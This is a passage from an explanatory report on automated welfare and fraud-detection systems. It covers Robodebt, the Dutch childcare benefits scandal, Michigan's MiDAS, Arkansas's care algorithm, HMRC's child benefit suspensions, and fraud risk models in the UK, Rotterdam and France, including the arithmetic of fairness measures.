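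The compensation averages A$3,800 per registered person, before A$35 million goes to the company that financed the litigation. Those who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. Others can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Claimants can also ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. Beach notes many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the settlement covers people who became psychiatrically ill after such a death. The law firm running the scheme expects to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

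### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a benefit that covers between a third and 96% of the cost of childcare, up to a maximum hourly rate. Between 2005 and 2019 the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and demanded that they repay the whole benefit, which often came to tens of thousands of euros.

Parents came under suspicion in several ways, only one of which involved machine learning. From 2013, the tax authority used a trained risk score to choose which applications officials would review. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory.

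In 2013 journalists revealed that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants to claim Dutch allowances and leave the country before anyone checked. Parliament demanded stricter enforcement, and the tax authority set up a team to look for childcare agencies that helped parents to cheat. When the team suspected an agency, it often treated the agency's customers as suspects too, assuming that 80% of them were fraudulent, though it had no figures to support this. At one agency in Eindhoven, a judge had found no fraud in 2012, and officials who visited 16 of its childminders in November 2013 found none either. In April 2014 the authority still classed 317 of the agency's customers as fraudsters, almost all of whom had dual nationality.

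About 8,000 more parents lost their benefit because of small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unreported change in income. It is unclear how many of the victims the risk score picked out, so the scandal is weaker evidence about machine learning than people sometimes assume.

The authority could also label a parent as deliberately or grossly negligent. It let ordinary debtors pay what they could for two years and then stopped collecting the rest, but parents with this label could not use that arrangement. A 2016 internal memo recommended the label for anyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit. It is unclear whether staff followed it.

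The National Ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case in August 2017 and recommended compensation. One of the authority's own lawyers warned that year that it was acting wrongly, but the warning did not change its policy. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw made the affair public in September 2018. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, abandoned its earlier support for full repayment. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. Each parent recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000. By 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 parents, well above the original estimate.

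### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported. It sometimes spread a person's wages evenly over three months, the same mistake as in Robodebt. When the records didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer in time, or chose an answer that the rules treated as an admission, the software made a finding of fraud without an official reviewing the case. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

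A finding of fraud requires evidence that the person meant to deceive, but MiDAS made findings automatically, based only on a difference between two records and the person's failure to explain it. The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 of these findings and overturned 93% of them.

Dedyaev puts the number of people falsely accused at roughly 40,000. Claimants and a trade union sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings that year. It settled their case in 2017, and the legislature amended the law. The agency also refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in a separate case, *Bauserman*, that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The ruling led to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in 2024. Shared equally among 40,000 people, it would come to $500 each.

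### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

The Arkansas system decided how much care people received and did not look for fraud. Under Medicaid, the state pays carers to help several thousand elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person, filled in an assessment and used her judgement to set the weekly hours. From January 2016 the nurse still asked the questions, but software used some of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed allowance of hours. The nurse could not change the result.

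The system had some basis in data, because the researchers who designed the groups had studied how much care people with different needs actually received. But Arkansas ran it as a fixed decision tree that was not updated with data from the people it assessed. Some people gained hours, while others lost many, including severely disabled people whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 although their condition had not improved.

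Some of these cuts followed from the allowance the state had set for each group. Others came from programming errors. The contractor had installed a version of the algorithm that left out problems caused by diabetes, and a separate mistake in the handling of cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong hours. These errors came to light only because of litigation.

People who had lost hours called Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued in federal and state court. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state's letters did not explain the cuts well enough for people to contest them. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the state from using the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The ruling therefore did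 not settle whether the 23 groups measured people's needs accurately. The state adopted a different assessment in 2019. The state court's orders protected people from further cuts but did not award damages for care they had already missed.

### What the software did and what the law required

| | Kind of system | Learned from past cases? | How an error became a loss | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
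| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Data match and averaging | No | The department raised a debt unless the recipient disproved the average | Two Federal Court cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits, 2005–2019 | Risk score and investigations by officials | Only the risk score | The authority demanded the whole benefit back | Press, parliament and a change in case law |
| MiDAS, automatic findings 2013–2015 | Data match and fixed rules | No | The software found fraud and the agency added a penalty | Lawsuits, then legislation |
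| Arkansas, 2016–2018 | Fixed decision tree | Not in use, though its designers had studied past care | No nurse could change the hours | State court orders |

Australia provides the clearest evidence that the software alone did not cause the harm. The department had matched the same kinds of records for over a decade, and officers had also used averaging in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. The big change in 2015 was that a mismatch between records became enough to create a debt. The comparison isn't perfect, because officers had chosen the most suspicious cases, while Robodebt covered nearly all of them. But it suggests that a crude data match does far less damage when it only leads someone to investigate.

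Robodebt also broke the law it was supposed to enforce, because the Social Security Act based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In the Netherlands, the law itself, as the tax authority and the courts then read it, was a large part of the problem. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parent should pay €2,000, but the parent pays only €1,500. A proportionate rule might cut the benefit by the unpaid share of the bill (500 ÷ 12,000), or about €417. The Dutch authority would have demanded the full €10,000 back. Better software would not have helped this parent, because the system had correctly found a shortfall.

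The law contained no hardship clause, and for years officials said they had no choice. But in 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that the authority could consider whether a demand was proportionate. The harshness therefore came from both the statute and how officials and judges had chosen to read it.

### What officials knew

Murphy had little evidence in 2021 that ministers or senior officials knew Robodebt was unlawful. He thought they should have known, but remarked that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as an explanation. The royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen.

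The documents showed that the proposal sent to ministers in February 2015 mentioned advice that the scheme would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and asked for the earlier legal advice. Officials supplied it with an untrue explanation that the department had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman concluded in a report that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report as proof for the next two years. The outside investigation made the scheme harder to stop because the investigators relied on the agency for their account of the law.

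In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled Social Services staff as they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The royal commission had criticised him for failing to make sure that Cabinet was properly informed. There was not enough evidence to prosecute the two officials, partly because criminal courts could not use their admissions to investigators.

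Beach thought the case against officials was strong from 2017 onwards, when the problems had become plain. But the government settled, so no court tested at trial what any of them knew. The second settlement still offered over four times as much compensation as the first, largely because of what the documents revealed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty on agencies to help the Ombudsman with investigations, and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Publishing the averaging rule would probably have exposed the error quickly, because anyone with an irregular income could have tested it on their own payslips.

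### How the burden of proof moved to the claimant

An agency that says someone owes it money normally has to prove it, but under Robodebt the department presented a figure and the recipient had to show that it was wrong, sometimes for work done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to ask a former boss for help. Officials left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, according to the overview on barnoldlaw.

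The department asked recipients for the evidence largely because of cost. It planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken its officers about 43 years at 20,000 reviews a year. Asking recipients made the job possible in theory, and there is a reasonable general argument for it, because people usually know more about their own earnings than the state does. The argument is strongest when the agency asks soon after the event, explains what it needs and checks that the letter has arrived. It is much weaker when the agency has the power to get the same facts from the employer, as this department did.

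The scheme also treated silence as evidence of debt. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. If the software flags 1,000 people, of whom 300 really owe money, and 60% of both groups fail to reply, the silent group contains 180 people who owe money and 420 who don't. That is 30% who owe money, the same share as before the department sent the letters. Silence is evidence of debt only if people who owe money are more likely to stay silent than people who don't. Even if 80% of those who owe money and 50% of the others stay silent, the silent group contains 240 people who owe money and 350 who don't, so most of the resulting debts are still wrong.

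People fail to reply for reasons that have little to do with guilt. Robodebt sent letters to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. MiDAS had the same fault, but the consequence was worse because it could treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. Dutch parents faced investigators who already assumed that four in five of them were guilty, and found it almost impossible to get a decision reversed. Arkansas accused no one, but a disabled person who wanted her hours back had to challenge a score that the state had not explained.

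The royal commission recommended that agencies stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly says otherwise, and that Australia restore a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts. These measures reduce the harm to claimants when a debt is miscalculated, though they do not make the calculation more accurate.

### Dedyaev's comparison of six American systems

Four disasters can't show how often systems fail or whether moving the burden of proof causes failure, because many agencies may move it without a scandal.

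Dedyaev's July 2026 comparison of six systems partly avoids this problem by including some that did not end in disaster. Two of them, MiDAS and a New York system, look for unemployment fraud. The others assign Medicaid patients to health plans in Illinois, screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, support young people leaving foster care in Washington State, and find people at risk of homelessness in Los Angeles County. Dedyaev used 52 documents to score each system on six features at two or three points in its history. The features included the quality of appeals, the role of human staff and who bears the burden of false positives.

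The sharpest contrast is between Michigan and Los Angeles. A mistake by MiDAS left the claimant with a debt and a penalty, while a mistake by the Los Angeles model means the county offers help to someone who might have managed without it. The Los Angeles model cannot punish anyone, and staff treat its output as a suggestion. Dedyaev found no drift towards control there over four years, although homelessness was rising and the state was under pressure over how it spent the money. He concludes that the decisive choice is who bears the harm from false positives.

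That conclusion is partly true by definition, because Dedyaev judges whether a system supports people or controls them by who bears those costs. The systems also do different jobs. An agency that hands out help can easily absorb a false positive, whereas one that looks for fraud eventually has to accuse somebody, though it can keep paying that person until an official confirms the accusation. Dedyaev describes the Michigan and Los Angeles systems as broadly the same type of risk prediction, which is doubtful because fixed rules produced Michigan's automatic findings.

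He argues that systems drift towards punishment because agencies can count money saved more easily than harm prevented. New York's labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but could not document the figure when the state's auditor asked. Robodebt's promised savings also helped it win Cabinet approval. But Dedyaev found that Los Angeles, Washington and, later, Allegheny County did measure and publicise the good their systems did, so agencies can correct the imbalance.

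Dedyaev also argues that these systems are far harder to reverse than to switch on. Michigan needed one administrative decision to start the automatic findings, but he counts nine years of lawsuits and legislation before they were fully reversed. By his own dates, the automatic findings lasted from 2013 to 2015, so most of the nine years went on winning compensation and changing the law. In one passage he also attributes MiDAS to the pandemic, although the system began years earlier. MiDAS is the only one of the six systems for which he could observe everything a reversal required.

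Robodebt, which was outside Dedyaev's sample, provides some support for his finding. Officials put the proposal to ministers on 12 February 2015, and a Cabinet committee approved it 41 days later. After the press exposed the faults, the government took almost three years to stop the scheme. But Dedyaev did all the scoring himself, and he acknowledges that conflicts leave more documents than quiet changes do. An agency that fixes a bad rule within a week is unlikely to be sued, so researchers can mostly study only the slow and expensive reversals.

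## What state auditors found in the British child benefit suspensions

Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped paying Child Benefit to 23,794 families because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. Most were still entitled to it. HMRC began correcting the mistake within weeks, far sooner than the agencies behind Robodebt or MiDAS, and researchers seldom get to study such quick reversals. HMRC had run a pilot the year before and then changed the procedure. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) compares the two versions, which helps to show what went wrong.

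### Matching flight records to benefit claims

HMRC pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Parents normally have to live in the UK to receive it, but after HMRC accepts a claim for a newborn, it may not hear from the family again until the child turns 16. If the family emigrates without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years.

To find these families, HMRC sent claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which receives passenger details from airlines. The Home Office checked them against its travel data and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. The data match used a fixed cut-off and no machine learning. HMRC told the auditor that its staff made each decision to suspend a payment.

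The travel data had known flaws. Airlines send the details before departure, so the data include people who then cancelled the trip or missed the flight. Britain doesn't collect border control data on people leaving, and the systems that the Home Office used for sharing held no such data on people arriving. The match also covered only flights. A family that flew to France and came home by ferry had a departure on record but no return, as did someone who flew out of Belfast, came back through Dublin and drove home across the land border. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data could prompt an enquiry but could not establish where anyone lived.

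In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and got back 4,262 matches. Experienced staff then looked for each person in the payroll records that employers send to HMRC, known as Pay As You Earn (PAYE). If someone still had a British job during or after the supposed absence, staff dropped the case. This check removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches, and other checks removed 79. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claims, suspended the payments at once and asked the families to prove they lived in the UK. It concluded that 2,245, or 61%, were ineligible.

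That was a good result for a benefit check. HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries find fraud or error in about 50% of cases. The 2,245 ineligible claims also made up only 1.1% of the random sample, so the match had picked out a group in which more than half the claims were wrong from a population in which about 1 in 90 was. (The true rate in the sample was probably higher, because HMRC did not investigate claims without a match.)

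The pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 families who turned out to be eligible. HMRC's performance figures covered suspected fraud, confirmed fraud and losses prevented. HMRC took the high rate of ineligible claims as support for suspending payments immediately.

### What changed in August 2025

HMRC had planned to run the full programme with experienced staff from tax credits, a benefit that was closing. Those staff weren't available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes judgement, because a pension can look like a wage and a company director can draw a salary while living abroad. HMRC decided the temporary staff could not do this and moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, when the family had already lost its payments.

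The period covered by the travel data also grew from 12 months to five years, which nobody had planned. The share of claimants with a match stayed about the same, so HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun. The longer period brought in old absences, including some from before the child was born.

The third change was a longer letter for everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), whatever their nationality. Some families who move there keep their entitlement under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU, and HMRC needed more information to identify them. The letter had 14 pages and over 70 questions, and HMRC sent it without testing it first. Families had a month to reply with bank statements, travel tickets, a letter from the child's school and a medical summary.

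HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and more than 5,000 a week by late October. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, but the number of phone calls HMRC handled for every 100 open enquiries rose from 4 in mid-September to 13 two weeks later. HMRC recognised the problem around the middle of October, when journalists and members of Parliament were also raising it.

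At the end of October HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. It apologised, gave families four more weeks to reply and let them confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. It also trained the new staff to run a simplified payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. If HMRC had kept the payroll check at the start, most of these families would probably not have received a letter.

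Even so, the missing check explains only part of the harm. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in September 2026 that about 14,400 of the families had proved eligible. Around 9,000 of them would therefore have lost their payments even if the simplified check had come first. They lost money because HMRC suspended payments before families could reply, as it had in the pilot.

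A family with two children receives £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates, so an eight-week suspension would leave it about £360 short until HMRC repaid the money. HMRC had finished its enquiries into 93% of the eligible claims by the end of December, so about 1,000 eligible families still had an open enquiry.

The match was least accurate in Northern Ireland. According to Marks, HMRC opened enquiries into 826 families there and found 744 of them eligible, so precision was about 10%, compared with 39% for the whole programme. HMRC later found that Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to places other than Ireland were ineligible about as often as claimants elsewhere in the UK, so the gap in the travel data probably caused the low precision. A pilot that reported only one overall rate was unlikely to reveal this problem.

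### Why the published percentages differ

News reports gave the share of families who were ineligible as 4%, 38%, 39%, 54% or 61%. Each figure has a different denominator or date.

| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 61% ineligible, pilot | 2,245 of the 3,656 enquiries opened after the payroll check |
| 54% ineligible, pilot | The same 2,245, out of 4,183 matches including those the payroll check removed |
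| 4.3% ineligible, December 2025 | 1,019 of 23,794 families, with thousands of enquiries unfinished |
| 38% ineligible, April 2026 | 9,010 of 23,794 families |
| 59% eligible or removed, April 2026 | 8,829 families confirmed eligible and 5,327 cleared by the payroll check |
| 39% ineligible, July 2026 | About 9,300 of 23,700 finished enquiries |

The National Audit Office chose 54% and 38% for its comparison because the payroll check came before the enquiry in the pilot and after it in the rollout. These rates are comparable because they count every match that HMRC investigated. It is also fair to leave out the people whom the payroll check cleared at either stage. The rates are then 61% in the pilot and 49% in the rollout, which narrows the gap from about 16 percentage points to about 13.

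HMRC thinks the rate fell because it let people confirm their eligibility by phone, and the auditor agrees that this probably made the check easier to pass. If so, some families living abroad kept a benefit they were not entitled to. The five-year period may also have brought in more people who had left and come back. HMRC changed several things at once, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

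The 4.3% comes from The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, which also reported that more than 17,000 families were legitimate claimants. The figure was misleading because enquiries into eligible families tended to finish first. Those families answered the letter or were cleared by the payroll check, while enquiries into people who never replied stayed open until HMRC ended their benefit in January and February. Among finished enquiries, the share found ineligible was 8% in December and 41% in February.

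HMRC's later table also shows only 12,800 families confirmed eligible by the end of December, with 10,000 enquiries still open. In January, HMRC had reported 5,600 open enquiries. The earlier count of 17,000 probably included families whose payments HMRC had restored before finishing its checks.

According to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, Marks said that the people in those 5,600 cases had not answered letters, phone calls or other contacts, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. If all of them are in the ineligible group, they make up about 60% of it. A failure to reply is better evidence here than it was in Robodebt, because a family that has emigrated is less likely to see a letter sent to its old address, but a family that has moved within Britain may not see it either.

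The 39% is therefore the share of families whose benefit HMRC ended, some of whom may still live in Britain. The number of families counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July as people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence. Marks expects the remaining requests to lower the rate by perhaps one more percentage point. An eligible family that never challenges the decision is still counted as a successful check.

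### How HMRC approved the changes

Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to move the payroll check and lengthen the letter. HMRC told the auditor that they had felt empowered to decide this at their level. HMRC's internal auditors reported in December 2025 that no single senior official had been responsible for the programme and that no committee had been assigned to approve its move from pilot to full operation. Nobody had formally assessed the risks, and the people running the programme had not consulted HMRC's customer service specialists about the letters.

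A cross-government board of officials and outside experts had overseen the pilot, as required by the law that let HMRC use the travel data. In June 2025 HMRC asked this board to support a wider rollout, and final approval came in July. HMRC did not mention the changes it had agreed in May, so the board was judging the results of a procedure that HMRC had already decided to alter. HMRC replied, correctly, that the board's approval covered the sharing of data and not what staff did with it. The board says it would still expect to hear about major changes, and it now asks agencies about them every year.

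HMRC had expected eligible families to face a "small additional administrational burden" and thought this better than asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility regularly. This is a reasonable argument for choosing whom to check, but a poor one for stopping their money first, and HMRC had no figures to show how much that added to the burden. It could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore a payment, or how many families had received the 14-page letter, though it believed that most had.

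HMRC pointed out that it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. That total is a poor measure of how many families suffered, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything.

### The redesigned checks and the money saved

HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. Families now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it makes a decision. HMRC again checks payroll records at the start of the process. The travel data match includes ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland. Families have to send two kinds of evidence instead of four. In the first months, a separate team checked every case.

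By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of the closed cases ineligible. Marks compares this favourably with the 39% in the first rollout. The comparison is premature, since five in six of the new enquiries were still open and the first rollout's rate changed greatly between December and February. The new procedure is a clearer improvement, because a family that answers in time no longer loses payments while HMRC checks.

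HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million gross, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. That is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or more than two and a half years of benefit for two children, so the estimate depends on how long these families would otherwise have kept claiming. After the pilot, HMRC expected to save £14 for every £1 it spent, while the government usually looks for at least £3. Marks now expects total savings over five years to fall short of the original £350 million. One proposal to make up the difference is to search a longer period of travel data, this time with safeguards.

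The Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach cavalier, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026). The National Audit Office was more sympathetic. In *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, its head, Gareth Davies, said that HMRC "should not be discouraged from pursuing innovative ways to reduce fraud and error". The pilot supports his view, because HMRC relies on families to report that they have moved, and its older methods missed those who didn't. But HMRC could have made most of the savings without suspending payments first, though it would have paid ineligible families for another month or two.

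### Trained models in Universal Credit

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning for a similar purpose. People waiting for their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance, and DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a trained model that scores these requests for fraud risk before the department pays. Staff then review the requests with the highest scores. Like HMRC, the department defends the practice by comparing it with asking everyone for evidence. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) says that would be inefficient and add steps for all legitimate claimants.

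The department published detailed fairness results for the first time in that assessment. The National Audit Office reports that the model referred too many people aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals, so these groups were more likely to have to find extra evidence. The department also found that the model was about three times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraud risk, and concluded that it was reasonable to keep using it.

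"Three times as effective" is hard to interpret without the base rate. If 3% of requests for advances were fraudulent and a model tripled that rate among the people it flagged, 91 of every 100 of them would be honest. If 20% were fraudulent, 40 of every 100 would be honest. The savings are also modest so far. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* puts them at £4.4 million, while the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) estimates all Universal Credit overpayments in 2024–25 at £6.35 billion, although advances are only a small part of the benefit.

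The department now wants to use a model on a much larger programme. In its Targeted Case Reviews, around 6,000 staff check existing Universal Credit claims selected partly by data matching. According to *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, the department expected about 30% of the reviewed claims to be incorrect. Since 21% of all Universal Credit claims contain an overpayment, the department apparently did not expect its selection to find errors much more often than random selection would, though the two figures come from different years and may define errors differently. A good model could spare many people an unnecessary review.

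On 19 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model to select Universal Credit claims for review. The department says that staff will make all decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

A month earlier, the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* had examined six examples of how the department tries out new ideas. The report was broadly favourable and found many of the elements of a good approach, including small tests before wider use. Its conclusion mentions AI that helps keep child maintenance payments going, but not the model for choosing reviews. HMRC had also run a small test first. Testing protects claimants only if the agency then uses the version it tested, or tests again after changing it.

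### What an auditor can demand, and when

The National Audit Office has a legal right to the departmental documents it needs for its work. In the Child Benefit case, it read unpublished business cases, data-sharing agreements and a review commissioned by HMRC's accounting officer. It also interviewed the officials who designed and ran the programme, and watched staff process cases.

Outsiders get much less information. *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026) is a written exchange in Parliament about the use of AI at the Department for Work and Pensions. Ben Spencer, an opposition member, asked how many claims AI or machine learning had referred for investigation, how many referrals proved right, and how the rates differed between groups, such as by age and race. Lilian Greenwood answered for the department in October 2026 that it did not use such models "to refer claims directly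 for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. Her answer is consistent with the department using a model to refer claims to staff for review, but it does not help outsiders judge that model. Academics face the same difficulty. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of Targeted Case Reviews, draws on interviews with 22 claimants, which can show what a review is like but not how often reviews go wrong.

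An auditor's access has limits too. The National Audit Office could not obtain the average time taken to restore payments, because HMRC lacked the data to calculate it. The National Audit Office also relied on HMRC's case figures without auditing them, and it did not examine individual claims or test the quality of the travel data.

The state auditors' report also came late for the families affected. They did their fieldwork between February and May 2026 and published in June, almost eight months after HMRC had stopped opening enquiries. By then HMRC had finished 99% of the cases and started the redesigned programme. Callers, journalists, members of Parliament and HMRC's internal auditors had identified problems earlier.

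Auditors can test government algorithms without waiting for complaints. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch counterpart of the National Audit Office, checked nine of them against a common set of requirements, including responsibility, data quality, privacy and security, and only three met them all. Such a review can find a missing safeguard before anyone loses money, but nine algorithms are a small part of what a government runs, and a system can meet the requirements on paper and still flag the wrong people.

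The National Audit Office's report came late, but it can still help future claimants. HMRC has accepted all of its recommendations, which include measuring claimants' experience and reassessing the risks whenever HMRC cannot get the staff it planned for. The Department for Work and Pensions is considering whether to use the same travel data to check its own benefits.

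## Fraud risk scores tested from the inside

Journalists, campaigners and one professional auditor have obtained parts of welfare and employment systems that agencies don't usually release. Some got the model, and others got a record of whom it had flagged and what investigators then found. In Amsterdam, outsiders could test both. The employment platform's workings are secret, but the other systems were trained models, so they provide more evidence about machine learning than Robodebt or HMRC's travel match.

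### Three measures of fairness and why they conflict

Researchers test a risk score for bias by comparing how it treats two groups, such as men and women. They often use one of three measures. The flagging rate is the share of the whole group that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom the system flags. Precision, as before, is how often a flag is right. A campaigner may care most that the system flags no group at a higher rate than another. An honest claimant cares about the false positive rate, and agencies tend to prefer precision.

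A system usually can't treat two groups equally on all three measures if their base rates differ. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, and 300 claims are wrong in group A but only 100 in group B. The table shows three ways of flagging claims, each of which makes two of the measures equal.

| Measures made equal | Group | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Flagging rate | False positive rate | Precision |
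|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate and precision | A | 60 | 40 | 10% | 5.7% | 60% |
| | B | 60 | 40 | 10% | 4.4% | 60% |
| Flagging rate and false positive rate | A | 65 | 35 | 10% | 5% | 65% |
| | B | 55 | 45 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| False positive rate and precision | A | 42 | 28 | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| | B | 54 | 36 | 9% | 4% | 60% |

The third measure comes out unequal every time. To see why, write *s* for the flagging rate, *p* for precision, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. There are two ways to calculate the share of a whole group that the system wrongly flags, and they must agree:

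*s* × (1 − *p*) = *f* × (1 − *b*)

If both groups have the same *s* and *p*, the left side is the same for both. Since *b* differs, *f* has to differ too. The only exceptions are a system that never flags an honest person and one that flags nobody.

This result applies only when base rates really differ, and it doesn't imply that the gaps must be large. The last two rows of the table show that equality can be a strange goal, because the system achieves it by flagging more people in the group that makes fewer mistakes.

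### Models without outcomes in Rotterdam and France

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, around 20 variables about language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It added up the results of 500 decision trees. Each tree used up to nine questions about a person and was built to correct the errors of the trees before it.

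Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the system, according to their *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. The city gave them the source code, internal evaluations and eventually the model. It refused to release the training data, but then accidentally disclosed it in a file of charts. Because the city did not release the labels showing who had broken the rules, the journalists could compare flagging rates but not false positive rates or precision.

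The journalists tested each input in two ways. They first compared groups directly and found that parents were almost 1.7 times as common among the highest-scoring tenth as in the data as a whole. But parents differ from other people in many ways, so the journalists then made copies of the data that differed only in the number of children each person had. When everyone had one child, the share above the threshold was only 1.09 times what it would be if having a child made no difference. Most of the first gap therefore came from other inputs that tend to go with having children, such as past relationships.

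In the second kind of test, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as the same people with good Dutch, and women were 1.25 times as likely as men. Some combinations of traits had much larger effects. When the journalists changed everyone's data to describe a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they changed it to describe a single Dutch man. Some of the altered profiles were implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact multiples.

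The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than picking people at random. About 21% of randomly chosen recipients had broken a rule, on purpose or by mistake. If "better" refers to precision, about 68 of every 100 people the model flagged had broken no rule. Age affected the scores more than any other input, and young people scored highest. Yet only 52 people in the training data, or 0.4%, were under 27, compared with about 7% of recipients.

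Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It said it had found similar bias itself, changed the inputs four times and stopped using the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. It also agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The model's code included a script for checking whether some groups were over-represented among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

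France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores more than 13 million households for fraud risk. *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes Lighthouse Reports' investigation with Le Monde, which had obtained the full code of the models CNAF used from 2010 to 2020. The code of the model in use at the time of the investigation had most of its variable names blacked out.

The French models are much simpler than Rotterdam's. In the 2014 version, each of 33 variables adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. If the total is *x*, the risk score is

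1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of about 0.4 gives 0.6. Of the households that the later model flagged, 89% had scores of at least 0.6, so the journalists used 0.6 as the cut-off. They fixed a few characteristics at a time and averaged the score over every possible value of the others. A family with a stable income scored 0.33 on average, and a person who worked while receiving disability benefit scored 0.66. A household at 0.52 could cross the cut-off just because it had last emailed the agency three or four months earlier, whereas two or five months would have lowered its score.

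CNAF released only totals for the outcomes. In more than 700,000 checks since 2019, 35% of households had to repay money and 17% were owed money, so at least 48% of the checks led to neither. Without a breakdown by group, the journalists could not tell whether households with high scores made more mistakes. CNAF said that statistics justified its variables and denied any discriminatory intent. Its director confirmed that the agency had never checked a model for bias.

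### CNAF's new model and the court case

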